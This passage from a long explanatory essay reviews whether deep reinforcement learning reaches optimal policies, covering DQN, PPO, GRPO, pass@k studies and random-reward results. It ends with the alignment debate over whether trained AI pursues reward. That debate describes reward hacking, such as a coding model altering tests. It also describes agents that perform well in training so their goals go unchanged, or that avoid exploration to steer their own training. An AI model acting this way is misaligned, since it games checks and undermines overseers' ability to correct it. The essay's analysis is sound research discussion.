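To remove the effect of luck, Berseth also used deterministic versions of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In these versions, an agent that repeats its best sequence of actions will get the same score again. The gap between the policy's score and that best score is therefore a lower bound on regret, provided that the network can represent the sequence. In Space Invaders, DQN's policy remained far below its best score even with random exploration switched off. In Breakout, switching off exploration brought the policy close to the average of its top 5% of episodes, so the random actions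 had caused much of the apparent gap. In many of the environments, the gap did not shrink with further training.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained other agents on all the experience a DQN agent had gathered on 60 Atari games, without letting them explore. More recent off-policy algorithms learned better policies from this fixed record than the fully trained DQN had. DQN's own data contained the information needed for a better policy, so its shortfall was not only due to a failure to explore.

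An exploration bonus might then help less than one would hope. Berseth gave both algorithms an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Returns rose, but so did the gap in return between the best experience and the learned policy. Berseth concludes that the experience was improving faster than the agent could learn from it. However, the gap was measured as a plain difference, which would double if all of an agent's returns doubled. A larger gap therefore doesn't establish that the agents learned from a smaller share of what they found.

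Exploration remains a separate problem. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that deep agents still use heuristics to explore, and that little if any work connects these heuristics to methods with proven guarantees.

### Larger networks

For years, making the network bigger did not reliably improve a value-based agent. In the 2018 experiments on the deadly triad, the larger networks achieved the best scores but also had the most inflated values under plain Q-learning. Berseth cites several papers from 2023 and 2024 in which larger networks did improve performance after changes to the architecture or the training procedure.

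In 2025, Berseth tested what the extra size improves. On the Atari games BattleZone and NameThisGame, DQN used either its usual network with three convolutional layers or ResNet-18, a much deeper image-recognition network. The agent generated better episodes with ResNet-18, but the gap between those episodes and the learned policy was much larger, even for episodes still in the replay buffer. On HalfCheetah, a shallow PPO network had almost no gap, but adding layers created one.

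These results come from three tasks with four runs each, and the measure is again a plain difference, but they complicate the idea that more resources bring systems steadily closer to the optimum. A larger network can raise an agent's return while leaving it further behind the best behaviour it has already produced. The training procedure matters too, as Obando-Ceron and colleagues' gains from smaller batches showed, so these results don't mean that size is the obstacle.

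### Simple policies before better ones

Gradient methods may also spend a long time at worse policies before reaching good ones. Elliott and colleagues trained a cheese-finding agent that went through several such stages. Its environment has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate regret exactly, even though the policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers. They trained the network with plain REINFORCE, without a baseline, using about 25 random seeds for each of eight settings.

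Complexity rose sharply each time regret dropped sharply. Elliott and colleagues measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which reflects how much of the surrounding parameter space gives nearly the same regret. A simple policy has a low coefficient because many settings of the weights produce it. In 23 networks trained under the same conditions, the coefficient averaged about 31 in the stage where the agent moved up and left at random, 107 when it headed for the top-left corner, and 562 once it went straight to the cheese.

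The paper's theory explains why learning might favour the simpler policy for a while. It concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a degree of plausibility based on the data instead of following a gradient. A group of similar settings can be more plausible in total than another group, despite higher regret, if it is large enough. After *n* episodes, the theory scores each group approximately by

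*n* × regret + complexity × log *n*

and Bayesian learning favours the group with the lowest score. Suppose that a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 30, while the best policy has a regret of 0 and a complexity of 110:

| Episodes | Score of the simple policy | Score of the best policy | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 307 | 760 | simple |
| 10,000 | 1,276 | 1,013 | best |

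The simpler policy is favoured until about 7,100 episodes, despite its higher regret, and the policy with lower regret is favoured after that. The weight on regret grows in proportion to *n*, while the weight on complexity grows only in proportion to log *n*, so with enough data the policy with lower regret is always favoured.

The theorem assumes that an optimal policy almost always receives the best possible return, as it does when the environment has no randomness. It doesn't apply directly to gradient training, and Elliott and colleagues leave the connection between the two open. Under REINFORCE, they did observe the order the theory predicts, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

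Higher discount factors delayed the move away from the first stage, because they reduce the value of the reward less when the agent takes a slow route to the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the cheese placed randomly in just under half of the episodes, some runs had not reached the optimal policy after five billion steps.

The complexity measure also detected a difference that regret could miss. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese are both optimal. The coefficient estimated on those episodes alone still averaged about 103 for agents in the corner-seeking stage and 246 for those in the cheese-seeking stage, though the second figure varied widely between networks. Zero regret in one set of situations therefore does not show what the agent has learned to do in others.

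### Superhuman scores and exact optima

Deep agents beat people at many games, and someone might reply that they must therefore be close to optimal. But a human score is just one point on the scale, and its distance from the maximum differs from game to game. Researchers usually report Atari results as a percentage, where 0% is the score of a random policy and 100% is that of a human tester. The best combination of settings in the 2018 study by van Hasselt and colleagues exceeded 100% on 21 of the 57 games. Its results included these:

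| Game | Points | Percentage of the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 797,776 | 5,719% |
| Pong | 20.3 | 113% |
| Breakout | 25.7 | 92% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1.0 | 0% |

A game of Pong ends at 21 points, so 113% is almost the highest score possible. We can't tell from the much larger percentage for Atlantis whether the agent was near the maximum. These training runs were short, and later agents passed the human score on far more games, but a higher percentage alone still doesn't show how close an agent is to the maximum.

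A direct test requires games whose optimum is known. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) created 155 such games from popular benchmarks: 67 based on Atari, 55 on the Procgen collection of video games and 33 on small grid worlds. They used a program to list every state of each game, in some cases more than 100 million, and calculate the best possible return. They then trained PPO and DQN for five million steps.

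A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the same environments random. At each step there was a 25% chance that the environment would repeat the agent's previous action. The number of environments in which each algorithm reached the optimal return was as follows:

| Algorithm | No randomness | Random repeats |
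|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95 of 155 | 96 of 155 |
| DQN | 117 of 155 | 76 of 155 |

Without randomness, at least one of the two algorithms found an optimal policy in 119 environments, and neither did in the other 36. No theorem guaranteed any of the successes, so the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that training will fail. The 36 failures show that training cannot generally be assumed to reach the optimum within a budget of this size. Neither family is reliably better, since DQN was ahead in the first set of experiments and PPO in the second.

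Success depended largely on whether an agent could act optimally by working out the value of each action under a policy that moves at random, and then always taking the action with the highest value. This was possible in 104 of the 155 environments without randomness, including the original corridor with one reward. If the agent tosses a coin in every cell of that corridor, going down from the middle is worth about 0.60 and going up about 0.15, and going down also has the higher value in the other two cells. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the other 51.

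Where the property holds, an agent doesn't need a long series of policy improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a simple algorithm that tries short sequences of actions and judges them by playing at random afterwards. It found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the environments. Their "effective horizon" for an environment is roughly the number of steps ahead that such an algorithm has to search exhaustively. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most about 10. Both PPO and DQN solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, although the worst case for a task of that length is about 10^25 steps.

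By contrast, if only one sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the task itself, and random exploration has almost no chance of finding that sequence. Many benchmark games give useful feedback for random play, which helps explain why deep agents do so well on them. The exact comparisons also cover only short tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues limited episodes to 10–200 steps to keep the number of states manageable, and they could not calculate the optimum for full-length Atari games.

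## Observations from language models trained by reinforcement learning

The best possible return is also unknown for language models. Researchers instead measure how often a model receives a reward, how that rate changes with more training, and which problems the model solves before and after training.

Text generation fits the standard reinforcement learning framework. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The current state and the chosen token completely determine the next state. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished response, for example by comparing its final answer with the correct one, and typically gives a reward of 1 or 0. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes the reward from a model that predicts human preferences.

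### GRPO, a policy gradient without a critic

Most reasoning models with published training methods are trained with policy gradients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists PPO, GRPO and RLOO as the main objectives for such models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares recipes from DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax, all of which use policy gradients. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes value-based methods for language-model reasoning as largely unexplored.

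GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response *i* is

A_i = (*r*_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO then uses this advantage in PPO's clipped objective for every token of the response. Suppose that two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

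In PPO, the critic estimates the value of each partial response, and changes in that estimate from one token to the next suggest which steps helped. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline instead of a critic, so it does no bootstrapping and critic errors cannot distort the policy's updates. But it gives every token in a response the same credit, including tokens in a mistaken step when the final answer happens to be right.

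GRPO also gets no learning signal from a group in which every response has the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one.

### The optimum under a reference penalty

With a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model, the objective becomes

J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

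where KL is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the trained model's own responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, which Yuan and colleagues give in terms of action values. For whole responses it is

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × exp(reward / β)

so the optimum is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward.

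Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right answer with probability 0.1, the rewards are 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for the right one, and β is 0.5. The wrong answer then has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the right answer has a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by their total gives the right answer a probability of only about 45%. A policy that always gave the right answer would earn the full reward of 1, but its penalty would be about 1.15, for a score of −0.15. The 45% policy scores 0.25, and even the unchanged reference model scores 0.1.

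A policy that perfectly optimises this objective therefore earns less than half of the available reward. The shortfall depends heavily on β. The optimal policy gives the right answer about 94% of the time at β = 0.2 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. The shortfall also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the right answer only once in a million attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would give it about 2% of the time. When two answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio between their original probabilities at any value of β.

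Many large training runs leave out the penalty, so the formula does not describe the training objective of every current system. Khatri and colleagues also left the penalty out, citing the reports on Magistral and MiniMax.

### Value-based attempts

The same formula provides a value-based way to train a language model. Taking logarithms gives

log π(response) − log π_ref(response) = reward / β − V

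where V is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the example above, V is about 0.49. The right answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.45, a change of 1.51 in its logarithm, which equals 2 − 0.49.

Yuan and colleagues' trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM) treats the model's raw token scores as action values and computes V from the scores for the first token. It reduces the squared difference between the two sides of this equation over a whole response. The method needs no critic or clipping and can work with a single response per prompt. It descends the full gradient, as Baird proposed for Q-learning. Random transitions can bias this approach, but text generation has none.

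Yuan and colleagues proved that a model with nearly the lowest possible loss is close to the optimum of the penalised objective, even if other policies produced the training data. The proof assumes that the network can represent the optimal action values and that the data cover the responses that matter. It doesn't show that gradient descent on a large network will reach such a low loss.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 25.8% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with four responses per prompt raised the average by a similar amount with both methods, to 45.4% with TBRM and 44.1% with GRPO. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) has since applied TBRM to arithmetic. *Q♯* (2025) introduced another value-based method that also has a proof of convergence to the optimal policy under mild assumptions.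 This method was more accurate than earlier value-based methods and stayed closer to the reference model.

### What the weighting of responses optimises

An algorithm without a reference penalty may still optimise something other than average reward. For questions with right and wrong answers, Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several common algorithms follow, on average, the gradient of the mean of *h*(*p*) over all questions. Here *p* is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and *h* is an increasing function that depends on how the algorithm weights responses.

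For basic REINFORCE, *h*(*p*) = *p*, so the objective is expected reward. Rejection sampling trains the model to imitate its own correct responses, and its *h* is close to log *p*. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when each reward is 0 or 1. If we ignore clipping and any penalty, GRPO's *h* is therefore approximately 2 arcsin √*p*, which has slope 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

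The slope of *h* determines how much weight each question gets in the update. With very many responses per question, the weights are:

| Chance of a correct answer | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

With only eight responses per question, the weights at a 1% success rate fall to about 7.7 for rejection sampling and 2.6 for GRPO, because most groups contain no correct response.

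These differences matter when questions compete for the same parameters. Suppose a network can either answer each of two questions correctly 70% of the time, or answer one correctly every time and the other 30% of the time. The first option has the higher average reward, 0.70 against 0.65, and REINFORCE's and rejection sampling's objectives are also higher for it. GRPO's objective is higher for the second option, at about 2.15 against 1.98. An exact step on GRPO's objective can therefore lower expected reward, which contradicts step 1 of the argument.

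These objectives no longer conflict if the network can answer every question correctly, because they then have the same maximum. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to plain *p*. They also point out that no policy-gradient method can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

### How returns level off

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with training compute. They fitted the success rate R on held-out problems to the curve

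R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is compute, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, for example, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times.

In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. But the curve's ceiling depended on the training recipe, even for the same model and training problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. The less precise run was therefore levelling off well below what the same network could achieve, which is evidence against step 2.

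Other changes also raised the ceiling, including longer responses and larger batches, although both slowed early progress. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found the opposite effect of batch size on Atari, where smaller batches helped. However, no single setting accounted for the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues started from their best recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in how fast they got there.

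A fitted ceiling is a weaker result than a measured maximum. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a curve with a ceiling and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to two training runs, then nearly doubled the compute. The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the run also trained on code levelled off. The two curves had been nearly indistinguishable over the range used for fitting, so a good fit early in training does not establish that a ceiling exists. It also does not rule out later improvement after a plateau.

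### Can training go beyond the starting model?

Training may teach a model to solve new problems or make it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers usually study which happens by measuring pass@*k*, the proportion of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

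Training can raise pass@*k* for small *k* and lower it for large *k*. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Average accuracy rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their starting models on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the competition benchmark AIME 2024, a starting model also solved nearly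 all the problems that its trained version solved.

They also compared six policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. On held-out problems, each trained model's single-attempt accuracy was more than 42 percentage points below its starting model's pass@256, and the algorithms differed by little more than one point. The starting model could already produce the responses needed for a much higher score, but none of the algorithms made it produce them reliably.

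Performance on the training problems is more direct evidence about step 2. In one of these runs, average accuracy on 2,000 training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. A network with billions of parameters could very probably store 2,000 final answers, so there was almost certainly a policy with a much higher reward that training had not found by the end of the run.

Yue and colleagues went further and concluded that the starting model limits what the trained model can do. Later work gives reasons to doubt this. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model could no longer solve a larger number that it had solved before, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

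They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts will almost certainly succeed within 256, so further practice on that problem cannot improve its pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on a few solutions. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from eight failed attempts, but their rule gives wrong answers a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from its usual mistakes and towards other responses.

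They then designed a method that concentrates updates on problems the model rarely solves. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the starting model and 46.7% for GRPO. These are 19, 16 and 14 problems out of 30, so the differences are small in absolute terms. All of these experiments used the same training set.

A model can fail 256 times in a row on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds in one of every 500 attempts on average, the chance of this is about 60%. Whether a solution counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows.

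The outcome also depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics usually lowered pass@1024 on mathematics benchmarks. On BoxNet, which the starting model rarely solved, the same kind of training raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also compared the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16. The starting model may have used those strategies too rarely for them to appear in its 16 responses. Cheng and colleagues proved in a simplified model that changing the frequencies of existing strategies can raise or lower pass@*k* without creating new ones.

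Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested the influence of earlier training by controlling all of it. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued with GRPO. Pass@*k* fell during GRPO if the network had gone through the first stage, but not if it started from random weights. Practice on the rare digits improved coverage at first, then reduced it as the network forgot the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off explains the conflicting results for language models, because forgetting hides the gains in familiar domains, while there is less to forget in unfamiliar ones.

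Other results fit parts of both accounts. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports gains on AIME at every *k* up to 256 after training on 128 problems that the model could not initially solve. The training used a curriculum with guidance from a teacher, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can do when the model has help finding correct solutions. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training improved arithmetic by changing the model's output probabilities and left its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

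These studies suggest that ordinary training mostly strengthens responses that the starting model already produces fairly often, though it can also make some very rare solutions common. In both cases, the result depends on the starting model, whereas a method that always reached the global reward optimum would earn the same reward from any starting point.

### Gains from random rewards

A model's test scores can improve during reinforcement learning even if the reward contains no information. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards produced large gains on the MATH500 benchmark for the Qwen-Math models, but not for several other model families. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three kinds of uninformative or misleading reward from that research. A random reward is 1 or 0 by chance. An inverted reward is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. The third kind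 is given only to responses that match a wrong answer the model commonly gives.

A random reward is a useful control because it gives every policy the same expected reward, which is 0.5 if rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely. Every policy then maximises expected reward, and the gradient of expected reward is zero. GRPO's advantages average zero whatever the model writes. Any consistent change in behaviour must therefore come from something other than optimisation towards higher expected reward.

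Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping was the cause. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.6 to 0.72 before clipping stops the increase, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping might thus favour responses that the model already considers likely. If those responses tend to be correct, perhaps because the model's earlier training data included the test problems, accuracy will rise.

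Researchers found that the Qwen-Math models had memorised a substantial part of MATH500, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traces the gains to memorisation and identifies the network layers involved. However, it treats every question that changes from wrong to right during training as one the model had already seen, so it assumes part of what an independent test would need to show.

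Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They derived a limit on the bias from clipping and concluded that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. They found that clipping makes the model's responses less varied, but that reduced variety alone does not raise accuracy. They also observed gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ model families, which contamination of Qwen-Math cannot explain. Another group they cite found that random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes caused a decline, and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations.

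Mathematics benchmarks often require the final answer in a box, and a model can lose marks for putting it elsewhere. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted any boxed expression that matched the correct answer, the starting model's scores rose on every benchmark. Part of the improvement from short training may therefore come from learning how to present answers.

The dispute is unsettled, but it affects how to read almost any claim about what reinforcement learning taught a language model. A higher score after training is not enough to show that the reward caused the improvement. A run with the same model, problems and algorithm but random rewards would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the procedure.

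### Unintended ways to earn reward

Random rewards can produce the behaviour that developers want without specifically rewarding it. In reward hacking, by contrast, a model earns reward through behaviour that its developers did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing a set of tests could alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

Even simple answer-checkers can reward responses that developers would not want, because they usually check the final answer and not the reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest problems that their models solved, those with accuracy above zero but below 5%. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the trained model reached the right answer to 25 such problems, but for two of them none of its correct answers came with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, this was true of two out of six. The starting model had one such case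 on each benchmark. These numbers are too small to show whether training made invalid reasoning more common, but they confirm that responses with invalid reasoning can earn the reward.

Learning to put answers in a box is a harmless example of adapting to the checker. The same training pressure could favour harmful behaviour if the checker had a more serious flaw. A model can find such a flaw without reaching the global reward optimum; it only has to try the behaviour occasionally and earn more from it than from its usual responses. GRPO strengthens a high-scoring response in the same way whether it solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the checker.

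Researchers cannot tell from the finished model alone whether such behaviour came from the reward or from earlier training on text. To find out, they would need to know how often the starting model behaved this way and whether the behaviour earned reward. They could then fix the flaw in the checker and repeat the training. If the behaviour became common only when it earned reward, the reward was probably responsible, but this would not show whether the model has reward as its goal.

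## What follows for arguments that trained AI will pursue reward

The proofs and experiments so far mainly concern the first two steps of the argument about AI risk, that each update raises expected return and that repeated updates reach the global reward optimum. The third step is that the resulting policy pursues reward as a goal. Turner disputed this step in a 2022 essay, arguing that reward is not, in general, the optimisation target of a trained agent. Several alignment researchers disagreed, and their replies help separate the arguments that depend on reaching the optimum from those that don't.

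### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a cleaning robot might have the task of putting rubbish in a bin, and get its reward when a person presses a button. A reward optimiser would press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor. The definition concerns choices, so it could apply to an agent that has no internal representation of reward.

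Turner's argument, which he later restricted to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, starts from the update rule. In REINFORCE, the return multiplies the change that makes recent actions more likely, and the network does not need to receive the return as an input. While the robot puts rubbish in the bin, its network processes information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens that processing. If the robot later discovers the button, its training will never have strengthened a choice made in order to press it, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to do so.

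The convergence theorems for tabular methods seem to support the argument that trained AI will pursue reward, but only if the agent tries every action in every state. These methods carry the value of a distant reward back to the agent's current state, which Turner compares to a learning rule that would force you to cross the world to take an addictive drug. A capable agent in the real world that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

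He also rejects the argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not pursue it above everything else. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching a goal or going to the only red object around.

Turner did not rule out agents that pursue reward. In one discussion he gave a 2–5% chance that agents would decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would care about reward to some extent. He has since withdrawn his argument that an agent forms its main habits before it knows what reward is, because language models have already read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, when reinforcement learning begins. In his follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward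 is the optimization target*, Turner considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022 but still predicts that standard training will not produce them spontaneously.

### The raspberry and the blueberry

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to the original essay that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. Turner answered that this fits "vanilla PG but not DQN". He pointed out that DQN's loss landscape shifts as the agent's behaviour changes the data in its replay buffer, the same feedback loop that let Q-learning settle on bad policies. DQN also learns nothing from experiences it has not had.

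Turner illustrated the problem with an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for eating raspberries and now comes to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. An agent that cares about raspberries would therefore stay out of the maze. Its training data would then never include eating the blueberry, so training would not reinforce seeking the larger reward.

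As Turner said in the same reply, policy gradients have a similar problem, because the gradient is nearly zero for an action the agent almost never takes. If the maze is long, DQN's random moves don't solve the problem either, because they would almost never take the agent all the way to the blueberry. Turner's argument therefore cannot depend entirely on the contrast between DQN and policy gradients.

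An agent that avoids the maze merely out of habit could easily lose that habit during training. Suppose it is trained using REINFORCE with a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, and has a one-in-a-million chance of going for the blueberry in each episode. It then has roughly a 60% chance of trying the blueberry at least once in a million episodes, and a single success would raise the probability per episode to about 99.8%. To keep its preference for raspberries, the agent would have to make such accidents so rare that none happens during training. The example therefore works best for an agent that understands its training and deliberately influences it. Researchers have begun to study whether language models could influence their own training by not exploring.

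Jacob Cannell objected that it would be odd for such an agent to predict how a reward would change its network, yet not act on its prediction of the reward itself. He expects any sensible agent that plans with a model of its environment to fetch the blueberry, unless it has some other reason not to. His example was EfficientZero, a program that learns such a model and uses it to search for high-value plans. Every new high-value plan it discovers is equivalent to a blueberry, so it would never improve if it avoided blueberries.

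This is convincing for programs like EfficientZero, whose designers made it choose actions partly by predicted reward. But an agent can predict a reward without wanting it. People who know that a drug would feel wonderful may refuse it because of what they would become, and Turner points out that people recognised vices as traps long before anyone knew about the brain's reward circuits. Cannell agrees that people behave this way, but he thinks pleasure is only one component of what they value. So they disagree about the standard by which a trained agent compares plans, which we can't infer from the agent's foresight.

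Even an agent that cares only about raspberries might have a reason to take the blueberry. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, describes an agent that performs well in training so that training won't change its goal. Steven Byrnes, who also took part in the discussion, said that whether this strategy works depends on the kind of update. If training evaluates whole policies at the end of each episode, it is more likely to change a policy that earns less, so an agent can protect almost any long-term goal by earning as much reward as possible. If training strengthens particular decisions as they happen, taking the blueberry makes the agent want blueberries, so it protects its goal by avoiding them. REINFORCE has features of both, because it updates after the episode ends but strengthens the particular actions the agent took.

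### When a small advantage is enough

Christiano agreed that gradient descent won't generally find optimal policies, but he doubted that this matters much for the alignment problem. In his view, if training could produce either of two policies, the fact that one has a lower loss is a strong reason to expect it, even if a third policy would do better still. He also expected a policy that understands the world and picks actions for their reward to outperform one that just tries to complete the task, because the rewards used in practice don't match the task perfectly.

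A simple model shows how little optimisation this requires. Suppose a policy can handle each episode in one of two ways. It can do the task as intended, or it can do whatever will score best. Both earn 1 in most episodes, but sometimes the evaluator makes a mistake, and then only the second way earns 1 while the first earns 0. The policy has a softmax score for each way and follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1. The table gives the approximate number of updates before it chooses the higher-scoring way more than half the time:

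| Episodes with a mistake | Starting at a 1% chance of the higher-scoring way | Starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 540 | 5 million |
| 1% | 5,400 | 50 million |
| 0.1% | 54,000 | 500 million |
| none | never | never |

A small advantage is enough if it recurs regularly and the policy already behaves in the higher-scoring way often enough. The model supports Christiano on the first point and Turner on the second, since the starting probability affects how long training takes as much as the mistakes do. It therefore matters that language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning starts. However, the existence of two separate ways of behaving within the policy is an assumption of the model, not a result. The model also doesn't show whether the higher-scoring one comes from a desire for reward or from a learned habit of pleasing evaluators.

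Turner mainly replied that training updates an agent only on what it has done. He imagined a glitch in the game StarCraft that gives a reward of a million for a sequence of 300 precise actions. Even an agent that got each action right 90% of the time would complete the sequence only about once in 50 trillion attempts, so training would never strengthen it. Christiano thought such cases were beside the point, because the behaviour that earns the most reward differs from the intended task in ordinary training too. If human ratings supply the reward, for example, an AI may almost always be able to earn slightly more by considering what the rater will like. Incomplete exploration could keep an agent from learning about a rare and extreme opportunity, such as seizing control of the reward, but not about these everyday ones.

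Christiano also asked why Turner's reasoning would not rule out things that training has clearly achieved. GPT-3, an earlier language model, presumably began by learning statistical associations between words. If gradient descent only strengthened existing processing, it is unclear how the model could have started to represent what words mean. Turner answered that GPT-3's training gave it an exact gradient towards the correct next word, which reinforcement learning does not provide. But he later dropped the claim that reward only strengthens existing computations, and now says that it also shapes new ones.

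### An outer algorithm that trains an inner learner

Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods, whose updates involve no planning for reward. The writer known as Gwern replied that the trained policy may do such planning even if the algorithm that trained it does not. He illustrated this with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers:

1. The left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays 0. REINFORCE trains a network that receives no input, and the network learns to choose left.
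2. Training stops and the experimenter swaps the payoffs. The network still chooses left, because it has no way to register the change. If training resumes, the network slowly unlearns the old choice, and it has to do so again after every swap.
3. REINFORCE now trains a recurrent network, which has a memory and receives the history of its rewards as input. The experimenter swaps the payoffs from time to time during this training.
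4. The experimenter freezes the weights and swaps the payoffs again. The recurrent network chooses the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly changes to the other one without any further training.

The short delay is sensible if the rewards are noisy. Suppose pulling the good lever wins 75% of the time and pulling the bad one wins 25%, with a 1% chance that the levers swap before each pull. After a long run of wins, the chance that the current lever is the bad one is about 0.5%. Over four losses in a row, that chance rises to about 4%, 14%, 35% and then 62%, so the best policy changes levers after the fourth. REINFORCE doesn't calculate these probabilities, but it favours a network whose memory does something equivalent, because that network gets more reward.

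Gwern concludes that the inner learner targets reward, even though it was trained with a plain policy gradient. The example shows that a training algorithm that does not plan for reward can still produce a system that does. Similarly, evolution has no foresight but produced people who can plan. Language models also have something like the recurrent network's memory, because they can respond to earlier text, including any reports of their scores. They also learn from text written by people who plan.

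But the bandit doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. His test requires a choice between reward and the task, and in the bandit the task is to get reward. Gwern also notes that a short rule, such as changing levers when recent rewards are too low, could replace the network with a tiny fraction of the computation. That rule responds to reward, but it would be a stretch to say that it wants anything.

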